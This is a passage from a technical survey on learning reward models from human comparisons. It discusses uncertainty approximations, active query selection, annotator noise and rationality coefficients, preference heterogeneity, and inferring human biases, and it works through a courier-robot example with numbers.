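where zᵢ is the difference between the two options' features in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first option wins. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. For a new pair with feature difference z, the variance of the predicted reward difference is zᵀH⁻¹z.

In the courier example, the owner's two answers, about detours of 2 and 5 minutes, gave a best estimate of g = 3.5. The curvature at that point is 0.30, so the Laplace approximation is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8. With a flat prior, g = 1 is 40 per cent as probable as the best estimate, and the approximation gives 39 per cent. The approximation is less accurate further from the best estimate. For g = 8.5, it gives 2.4 per cent when the exact figure is 4.4 per cent, so it underestimates the chance that the owner cares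 a great deal about lawns.

The method adds little computation. Cercola and colleagues' last layer has about 512 parameters, so the matrix has about 262,000 entries. The method's main weakness is that it ignores uncertainty about the features. If a network computes the same features for a lawn and a flower bed, z is zero for two routes that differ only in which one they cross. The method then computes zero uncertainty for that pair and never selects it as a question. In the language-model experiment, Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million parameters but estimated uncertainty only for the last layer.

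### A few directions through parameter space

Zhou and Biyik allow for uncertainty in every layer, but only along a limited number of directions. They briefly train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the parameters moved most. Any candidate network has the form

θ = θ* + Au

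where θ is the full list of parameters, θ* is their value at the end of the brief training, the columns of A are the directions, and u holds 200 coordinates. The learner keeps a Gaussian posterior over u alone. Its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries, compared with tens of millions for all the parameters of even the small networks in their main tests.

An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates this posterior after each answer. Let m and Σ be the current mean and covariance of u, p the predicted probability that A wins, and y the answer, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. In simplified form, the update is

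K = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V)

new mean = m + K(y − p)

new covariance = Σ − KhᵀΣ

The vector h measures how p changes with each coordinate, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one. The filter uses only the latest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all the earlier ones.

This made the method much faster. Learning from 60 chosen questions took 12 minutes, compared with 355 minutes for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 minutes for a method that samples the last layer's posterior. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to the same amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn.

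The filter can fail because it treats a yes-or-no answer as a measurement with Gaussian noise. Suppose the designer's estimate of g has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the owner chooses path B over path A. Exact inference at β = 1 raises the mean to 2.41. The filter raises it to 2.40 if V is 0.25, the true variance of an answer equally likely to be yes or no, but to 2.94 if V is 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik use. They chose their noise settings by trial and error and found the results sensitive to all of them. When updates were too strong, predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily worsened.

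The directions also limit the learner, which cannot reach a reward outside them however many questions it asks. Random directions also work, and they caught up with the learned ones as Zhou and Biyik increased the number of directions. It is unclear whether either kind would be adequate for a reward model the size of a large language model.

### Optimal design

Statisticians have a long-established alternative that starts from the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of answers can pin down the weights. For comparisons, it is the matrix H above without the prior term. D-optimal design picks the comparisons that make its determinant as large as possible, which shrinks the overall region of plausible weights. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

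1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

so the best pair is one whose reward difference is uncertain and whose predicted answer is not lopsided. When little uncertainty remains, information gain ranks pairs in almost the same way. G-optimal design instead reduces the largest remaining variance of any pair's predicted difference.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria can waste questions if the aim is to predict which option wins. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, so a rule that targets the largest uncertainty asks about it. But its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

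margin of error − |estimated difference|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it asks about the second.

Their theoretical guarantee applies to a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds and drops each pair once its winner is clear. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds the right winner for every pair in a fixed pool. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is, apart from constants and logarithms,

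ρ* = the smallest achievable value of the largest zᵀH⁻¹z / (true difference)²

The maximum is over all pairs in the pool, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing the questions among them, with H computed per question. Zhao and Jun call the guarantee instance-dependent because ρ* is small when most pairs are easy, whereas earlier guarantees assumed the worst case. They illustrate the potential saving with d pairs that give no information about each other, where one pair has a small true difference ε and the rest have a true difference of 1. A G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

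The guarantee requires a reward that is exactly linear in known features, answers that exactly follow the assumed model, and no ties. The algorithm must also be able to repeat a question many times and get an independent answer each time, which is doubtful for a person who remembers their previous answer. At the end, it repeats all the questions from its main rounds, because the proof requires answers to questions that did not depend on earlier answers.

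Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any method needs. Their leading term is within a factor of about 19 of this limit if no true difference exceeds 5, but the factor grows to about 2,750 if differences reach 10. The other terms can be much larger than the leading one. For one of their simulations, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the warm-up stage alone requires more than 3 million labels, while the practical version they tested used 75.

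### Comparisons with random questions

In the earliest comparison, in 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose questions either by disagreement within their ensemble or at random, using labels that a program computed from the true reward. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, according to Cercola and colleagues' account of the reported results.

Zhou and Biyik ran a broader test on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each method started with 8 labelled comparisons and queried 60 more. A simulated annotator answered according to the Bradley-Terry model and favoured the worse option in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of answers. The score was the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve for new comparisons, so methods scored higher if they predicted answers well and learned to do so early.

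| Approximation | Gain of active over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble but made no significant difference to the subspace filter, the method Zhou and Biyik proposed. When both used active questions, the filter still beat the ensemble by 0.05, so the filter with random questions must also have beaten the active ensemble, by about 0.04. The method of inference from each answer mattered more here than the choice of questions. These differences had little practical effect, since policies trained on the rewards from all the active methods performed about equally well.

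Cercola and colleagues report the largest gains for language models. They used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and replaced human annotators with PairRM, an existing reward model. With 1,400 labels, their reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of new answers correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for random selection, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent.

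These gains are less certain than they look. The figures for active selection come from the best of five settings, although all five beat random selection at both sizes. The larger gain comes from a single run in which random selection did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so chance probably had a sizeable effect. The best setting in that run also chose the second answer in each pair for its high predicted score rather than its uncertainty. The improvement may therefore come more from comparing good answers than from asking informative questions.

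A similar doubt applies to *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers from 30 language models and had another language model judge one pair per prompt. Their two new selection rules outperformed random selection and several standard active methods. They report results as good as or better than those of static methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. But the two rules look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and a rule that looked only for the greatest uncertainty did less well. The results are therefore evidence that some pairs make better training data than others, but not that asking the most informative question works best.

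*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. The models generated new answers during training, and existing reward models or versions of GPT-5 labelled them. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the reward implied by DPO. Overall, win rates against the starting model were no better with active selection than with random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B did worse with active selection.

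When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless on randomly selected pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, because the model collapsed in some runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences between the two methods were much smaller for stronger models. Each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long as a cycle of random selection, though that would matter less if people supplied the labels, since their time may cost more than the computation.

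Differences in the pool of answers may partly explain why these two studies conflict. Thirty models produce answers of widely varying quality, so choosing well among them can help a lot. Answers from a single model are more alike, and Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from such a pool are already informative. However, they tested only one active rule, and it did not use information gain.

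### Why a simulated annotator flatters the method

If a simulated annotator follows the human model that the active learner assumes, the learner correctly predicts on average which questions will be informative, apart from errors in approximating the posterior. Real people can depart from the model, and active selection can make the resulting errors worse by repeatedly choosing questions for which the model is wrong.

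Suppose g is 1, and the courier robot considers 1 and 3 possible. It can ask about paths A and B, or ask the two-lawn question, which offers a 2-minute path across two lawns or a 6-minute path across none. The owner answers the first question as the model predicts, choosing B 27 per cent of the time. But the owner dislikes the thought of a robot crossing two lawns in a row, and so chooses the 6-minute path 55 per cent of the time, rather than the 12 per cent the model predicts.

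The active learner always asks the two-lawn question because that question has the higher expected information gain. Each choice of the long way multiplies the odds of g = 3 by about 7.4, and each opposite choice divides them by the same amount. Because the owner chooses the long way slightly more often, the learner's probability for g = 3 eventually approaches 1, even though that value is wrong. A learner that picked between the two questions at random would settle on the correct value, because the answers about A and B would outweigh the misleading answers to the two-lawn question. Tests with a simulated owner who followed the Bradley-Terry model would never reveal this weakness.

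When a reward model or language model serves as the annotator, its labels do not exactly match the assumed formula, but they still lack much of what makes people difficult to learn from. A single model's labels do not vary with fatigue or mix the preferences of several people. If the model always picks the answer it scores higher, its labels are also consistent for near ties, where people's answers are closest to random. This consistency favours selection rules that seek out near ties.

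Only two of the recent comparisons used labels from people, and their results conflict. Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on HH-RLHF, training a linear reward on features from a fixed Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The learner requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out labels better on average than random selection and four other rules, but Zhao and Jun show this in a chart without exact figures. They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight new answers, and two other reward models judged the picks. The rule again did best, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. Each pair in the dataset has one fixed label, so the learner could not ask for a fresh answer to the same question, as the algorithm with the guarantee must.

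Zhou and Biyik repeated their control experiment with labels from crowdworkers, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five approximations. They think this is probably because the crowdworkers differed in their preferences, which a model of a single annotator cannot capture. A mismatch between the Bradley-Terry model and how each person answers could have had the same effect, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. In both studies, people had given their labels in advance, so neither shows how people respond to questions that a learner chooses during learning. If annotators' preferences do differ, a learner may also need to choose whom to ask.

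## Estimating how noisy each person and each kind of feedback is

Choosing whom to ask requires some idea of how reliable each person is. In the noisy-rational model, the rationality coefficient, β, represents this reliability, but designers rarely measure it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier work usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot by hand can be much harder than comparing two clips, so the same value may not suit both.

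The value of β matters a lot when there is little evidence. The courier's owner chose B, B and A, which gave a probability of 0.73 that g = 3 at β = 1. At β = 5, the same choices give 0.993. The A cancels one B, and the other B multiplies the odds that g = 3 by 148 instead of 2.7. A robot that assumed β = 5 would also have little reason to ask anything further, because only 0.06 bits of uncertainty would remain, compared with 0.84 bits at β = 1.

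The choices suggest that β is 1 rather than 5. An owner with β = 5 would pick the worse path about once in 150 trips, so one such choice in three trips would be surprising. Averaged over both values of g, the sequence is about 30 times as probable at β = 1 as at β = 5. A designer who began with equal probabilities for the two values of β would become 97 per cent sure of β = 1 and 74 per cent sure of g = 3. The designer can estimate β here because the paths differ by exactly one minute under both values of g. If the size of the difference were also unknown, the designer could not separate β from the scale of the reward.

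### Calibrating on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues get round this by assigning the person a reward. They tell the person what to want, collect some feedback, and choose

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ log P(response | assigned reward, β)

The designer knows how good each option is under the assigned reward, so the designer can estimate β directly from people's errors, with a separate estimate for each kind of feedback.

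Suppose the designer asks the courier's owner to act as though crossing a lawn is as bad as a 3-minute delay, which makes path B better by one minute. The owner picks B in 15 of 20 comparisons, so β̂ = ln(15/5), or about 1.1. When steering the robot with an awkward joystick, the owner gets it onto path B in only 12 of 20 attempts, so β̂ = ln(12/8), or about 0.4. A later comparison that favours B should then triple the odds of g = 3 against g = 1, while a demonstration along B should multiply them by only 1.5. But with only 20 responses of each kind, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the two true values could easily be equal.

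Ghosal and colleagues tested the procedure with simulated people on 10 × 10 grids of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. They used demonstrations, comparisons, and a form of switching off in which the person chooses when to stop a planned trajectory. For each kind of feedback, they fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four assigned rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much less regret than the default of 1, and about as little as the true β. Fitting also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism.

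Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. For each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four. They had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, and the fitted β led to better inference from demonstrations than β = 1. It did no worse with comparisons, since people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting β was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

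Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get someone to act on an assigned reward in this way. A person who has to remember that lawns cost 3 minutes may make mistakes they wouldn't make about their own lawn, or may take less care because nothing is at stake. The researchers suggest that designers could instead estimate β while the reward is unknown, by averaging over the candidate rewards. The calculation with B, B and A was a small example of this.

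### Too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who can't measure β accurately should err on the low side. In the courier example, if the owner's β is 1 and the designer assumes 5, a single choice leads the robot to assign 99.3 per cent probability to a value of g that is wrong 27 per cent of the time. If the owner's β is 5 and the designer assumes 1, the robot assigns only 73 per cent probability to a value that is almost certainly right, and a few more questions will raise that probability close to 1. In the simulations, too, overestimating β generally increased regret more than underestimating it.

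They also claim to prove that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the designer assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the result does not hold in general. For example, if an owner with g = 3 always takes path B, those choices are more probable under g = 12 than under g = 3 at any positive, finite β.

With plentiful data, underestimating β can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose again that g = 3 and the owner's β is 5, so the owner takes path B in 99.3 per cent of trips. A designer who assumes β = 1 can explain this consistency only by a strong preference, and will estimate g = 7. In the second town, where going round takes 5 extra minutes, the robot would go round although the owner would cross. Assuming β = 5 when it is really 1 gives g = 2.2 and the right behaviour in both towns. A designer with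 varied data can avoid this distortion by also estimating the weight on minutes, because a wrong β then only rescales all the weights. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations used five pieces of feedback and rewards of a fixed overall size, so they show the danger of overestimating β more clearly than the danger of underestimating it.

Underestimation also causes problems when the robot chooses between kinds of feedback. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed β was 1 for all three overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons. Using the correct values to choose its questions made a large difference.

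Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, it affects which kind is most informative. In the simulations, demonstrations gave the most information at high β, but comparisons gave more at low β. A careless demonstrator chooses from a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can offer just two whose differences are informative. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore not always the best order.

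### A separate β for each annotator

If people share a reward but differ in reliability, their answers should count differently. Suppose three members of the courier owner's household agree about lawns. One has β = 3 and chooses B, and two have β = 1 and choose A. The first answer multiplies the odds of g = 3 by e³ and the other two together divide them by e², which leaves a probability of 0.73 for g = 3, even though the majority chose A.

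A designer can estimate these values without calibration by checking how well each person's answers fit a reward inferred from everyone's answers. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) contrasts majority voting, which treats annotators as equally reliable, with methods that learn each annotator's reliability. The estimate assumes that everyone shares the same reward. Someone with unusual but perfectly consistent tastes would therefore look careless, and someone who reliably wanted the opposite of everyone else would get a negative β.

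People can differ widely in how noisy their judgements are, even when the question has a correct answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true difference was known, as in calibration. The slope of each person's choice curve, which serves as β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

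Whom to ask depends on the question. The Fisher information in one answer about the difference in reward between two options is

β² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. For two nearly equal options, an answer from the person with the steepest slope carries 36 times as much information as one from the person with the shallowest. When the options differ by 3 units, the order reverses, and the less sensitive person's answer carries about 15 times as much. The sensitive person would almost certainly choose the better option whether the difference were 3 units or 6, so the answer reveals which option is better but hardly anything about by how much.

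Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the question and the annotator together, including one that applies D-optimal design to every pair of question and annotator. They add that a single β per person may be too crude, because someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some models therefore let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Each additional β has to be estimated from its own data, which is difficult when most annotators give only a few answers.

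### Close calls and hidden differences

Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. Xing instead gives each question its own coefficient:

log odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × (difference in reward)

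Here β measures how much attention people can give to the difference, and η is any tendency unrelated to the reward, such as habitually picking the answer on the left. The reward is the one the person would apply after considering everything relevant. Xing borrows the equation's form from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort, but treats the equation as an assumption about the labels.

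Unequal attention can make a Bradley-Terry fit rank a worse answer above a better one even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and η is zero.

| Pair | True difference | β for this pair | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

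The fit adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. If every pair appears equally often, this ranks answers by their average share of wins. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and 88 per cent against C, an average of 64 per cent, so the fit puts B first. B benefits because its advantage over C is easier to see than A's, even though A's is larger.

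Collecting more votes would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. A more flexible reward model would not help either, because Xing proves that suitable values of β and η can make any set of rewards fit the observed choices. Even when low attention does not mislead, it increases the number of answers a designer needs. If β is 0.05, it takes at least 324 answers to tell whether A is 2 units better or 2 units worse than B with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

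Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any loop of models would sum to zero. In the example they don't, because going from A to B to C gives 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, while going directly from A to C gives 0.4. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the log odds that did not cancel made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). No single set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the best one loses only about 0.003 bits per vote. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence about attention.

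### When people want different things

So far the annotators have disagreed because some of them made mistakes, but they may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A by 0.5 units and 40 per cent prefer answer B by 3 units. B is better by 0.9 units on average, although most people prefer A.

| β | People who prefer A: share choosing A | People who prefer B: share choosing A | Everyone: share choosing A |
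|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

At β = 1, the pooled choices favour B, because people who slightly prefer A often pick B by mistake, while people who strongly prefer B rarely pick A. At β = 10, hardly anyone errs, so A wins because more people prefer it. The winner changes from B to A at a β of about 3.2. Strength of preference affects the pooled choices only through people's errors, so a designer who trained annotators to be more careful could get a reward model that favours the answer with the lower average reward.

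In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be who is answering, their mood or the instructions they were given. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit by reading about it and 20 per cent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but four out of five users say no, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

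Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited comparisons ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. The Borda count is also what put B ahead of A in Xing's example. This ranking agrees with average reward if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every option. The two rankings differ in the Pell Grant example because the variation is concentrated in one option. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the analysis to DPO, which also follows the Borda count.

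We cannot separate β from the scale of the reward by observing choices, so comparing strengths across people requires assuming that a unit is worth the same to everyone. The average of 0.9 units is meaningful only under that assumption.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that represents disagreement by outputting a distribution of rewards for each answer. In 2023 they tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion for each pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Without this cautious scoring, the distributional model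 did worse than the standard one, at 32.1 per cent, so modelling the disagreement was not enough by itself.

### Why pairs hide the mixture

A designer cannot always recover the separate groups from pooled comparisons, no matter how many are collected. Consider two populations that rank answers A, B and C without error. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a designer who gets each comparison from a new anonymous person cannot tell the populations apart, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the difference immediately.

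Raheja and Pochhi state the general result in their survey that pairwise preferences do not identify the mixture and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues for collecting three-way preferences.

An agreement rate has the same ambiguity. If every pair in HH-RLHF were alike, and the original and new annotators came from the same population, the 56.1 per cent agreement that Wu measured would correspond to a vote of about 67 to 33 on each pair. That split could arise because everyone slightly prefers the same answer and judges carelessly, or because two-thirds firmly prefer one answer and a third firmly prefer the other. Agreement could also be lower if the new annotators judged by helpfulness where the original ones judged by harmlessness,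 since the dataset mixes the two criteria.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking the same person twice can separate these cases. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, at β = 1, two different people would disagree 48 per cent of the time, but one person asked twice would give different answers only 32 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same preference, both figures would be 48 per cent. The gap between the two rates is exactly half of what the paper calls persistent disagreement, the variance between people in how far they lean towards one answer.

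Some people have no preference but must pick something. In the Chatbot Arena data, voters called 31 per cent of comparisons ties, which a two-button form would have recorded as preferences. Adding a "neither" button reveals this share, while repeating questions does not. A designer who knows both quantities can decide whether to average out the noise, learn separate rewards for different people, or ask a better question.

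Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method assumes that a person's second answer to a question is independent of the first, but people who remember their first answer will repeat it, so noise will look like a firm preference. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For a single question, if the true values lie 0.1 from the thresholds between these decisions, being 95 per cent sure of the right decision takes about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers, plus many single ones.

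Response times might provide similar information without repeated questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, b or −b. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in reward between the two options. The probability of choosing the first option is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b, but a stronger preference also leads to a faster decision. At β = 10, where the pooled choices reflected only how many people preferred each option, the people who slightly prefer A would take about six times as long on average as those who strongly prefer B.

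Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time and prove that the average of the weighted choices recovers the average difference in reward, even if each anonymous person answers only once. They also estimate b from the response times. On synthetic data and a real dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, they report that their method did about as well as one given b in advance, while a method that used only choices had an error that did not go away with more data.

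The main proof assumes that everyone has the same b, which amounts to assuming the same β. If some people simply decide faster, the method will treat their preferences as stronger. Reading time also complicates the method for language models, because an annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers before beginning to choose. In addition, the usual preference datasets do not record response times.

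## Systematic bias and the limits of inferring it from behaviour

A rationality coefficient describes how often a person errs, but not in which direction. Suppose the courier's owner cares only a little about keeping off lawns, with g = 1, but wrongly believes that path B takes 2 minutes, the same as path A. Path B then looks better by one minute, and at β = 1 the owner takes it 73 per cent of the time. A designer who assumes that the owner knows the true time of 4 minutes will estimate g = 3, and observing more trips will only narrow the estimate around that wrong value.

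Noise alone could not have caused this, because an owner with g = 1 and accurate beliefs would take path B at most half the time, however carelessly they chose. A systematic bias can make the owner take path B more than half the time, reversing the apparent preference. On these two paths, the owner's behaviour depends only on g minus the extra minutes they believe path B takes, so we cannot distinguish an owner who has g = 3 and knows the extra time from one who has g = 1 and doesn't, however many trips we observe.

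*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. Correcting for the wrong bias is also risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blames impatience instead of a bad estimate might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

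### Changing the planning equation

A person who plans perfectly satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state when the best action is taken. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents each bias as a change to one part of this equation.

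| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random error | A softer average, weighted towards the better actions, replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Raising each probability to a power n above 1 makes likely outcomes look more certain |
| Optimism | Multiplying each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) makes good outcomes look more likely |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size |
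| Short-sightedness | The discount factor γ is lower, or planning stops after h steps |

In the earlier example of a gate that is unlocked half the time, an attempt is worth −1 if the gate is open and −9 if it is locked, or −5 on average, and path B is worth −4. An optimist with ω = 0.1 gives the open gate a probability of 69 per cent and values the attempt at −3.5, so this owner prefers the gate. A designer who knows about the optimism can include it in the human model and apply Bayes' rule as before. Otherwise, the designer must attribute the choice to carelessness or to some other reason for liking the gate.

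Hyperbolic discounting is a time bias that divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. At k = 1, 100 dollars today is worth more than 110 dollars tomorrow (100 against 55), but 110 dollars in 31 days is worth more than 100 dollars in 30 (3.4 against 3.2). Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available. Standard exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

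To turn this into behaviour, one also has to say what people expect of their future selves. Evans and colleagues use

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

where d is the delay from the moment of planning and a′ is the next action the person expects to take. A "naive" person expects to choose a′ by today's priorities, with delay d + 1. A "sophisticated" person knows that the delay will have shrunk to zero by then, and predicts a′ accordingly. Both choose with some noise, as in the noisy-rational model.

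### Inferring the bias and the preference together

Evans and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although she could have gone to a branch of the same shop nearer her starting point. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the café is worth 24, and k = 1 per minute. At the start, the nearer branch is 4 minutes away, with a discounted value of 10/5 = 2, and the café is 8 minutes away, with a discounted value of 24/9 ≈ 2.7, so Alice heads for the café. Four minutes later, the second branch is 1 minute away and the café is 4 minutes away. The discounted values are now 5 for the doughnut and 4.8 for the café, so she gives in.

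Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees this and takes a 10-minute route that avoids the second branch. At the start, that route is worth 24/11 ≈ 2.2, which is still more than the nearer branch is worth.

The designer has to infer Alice's preferences from her walk. If k = 1 and Alice made no random errors, the café must be worth more than 18, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 25, or she would have resisted the second branch. If k = 0.2, the range is 14.4 to 15. Below k = 0.125, no value fits, and the designer has to attribute the walk to noise. The designer therefore has to infer the strengths of the bias and the preference together.

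Evans and colleagues describe each candidate person by a reward, a set of beliefs, a type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), a discount strength k and a noise level. They start with uniform priors and compute over a grid of all the combinations. Allowing for ignorance in the model adds more possible explanations. For example, if Beth's route also includes a noodle shop that is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

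In one test, a person chooses doughnuts twice and then takes a long detour to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third choice as noise. A model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise.

They then asked people to judge the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three choices, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, but with 50 people chance alone moves such a share by about 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The results were clearer for 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation for the two walks. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without that evidence, more often mentioned false beliefs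 or a preference for one branch over the other. The model also ranked these above time inconsistency, which explains the walks only under a narrow range of rewards.

These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other, but neither could be checked for accuracy because the true preferences were unknown. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

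When the reward is known, an agent's beliefs can sometimes be inferred from its choices. Rawat and Rust discuss a server who gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and reasonable limits on the form of the beliefs, the server's choices reveal what the server believes about the relevant probabilities. If both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, a range of explanations usually fits the behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this range as given for artificial agents. Instead of choosing one model of an agent's beliefs, it examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation under all the models that fit its behaviour.

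### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues tested whether a perfect planner is the easiest person to learn from, using simulations in which they could set both the true reward and the bias. They generated 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. The reward had 64 possible values, and the robot saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. It computed the exact posterior using the correct model of the bias. The score was the log loss, which is low when the posterior gives the true reward a high probability.

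With 30 steps, every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting that led to better inference than perfect planning. Optimism at ω = 3.16 did best. The comparison used the best setting of each type, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Biased behaviour can therefore be more informative, but these results don't establish that it usually is.

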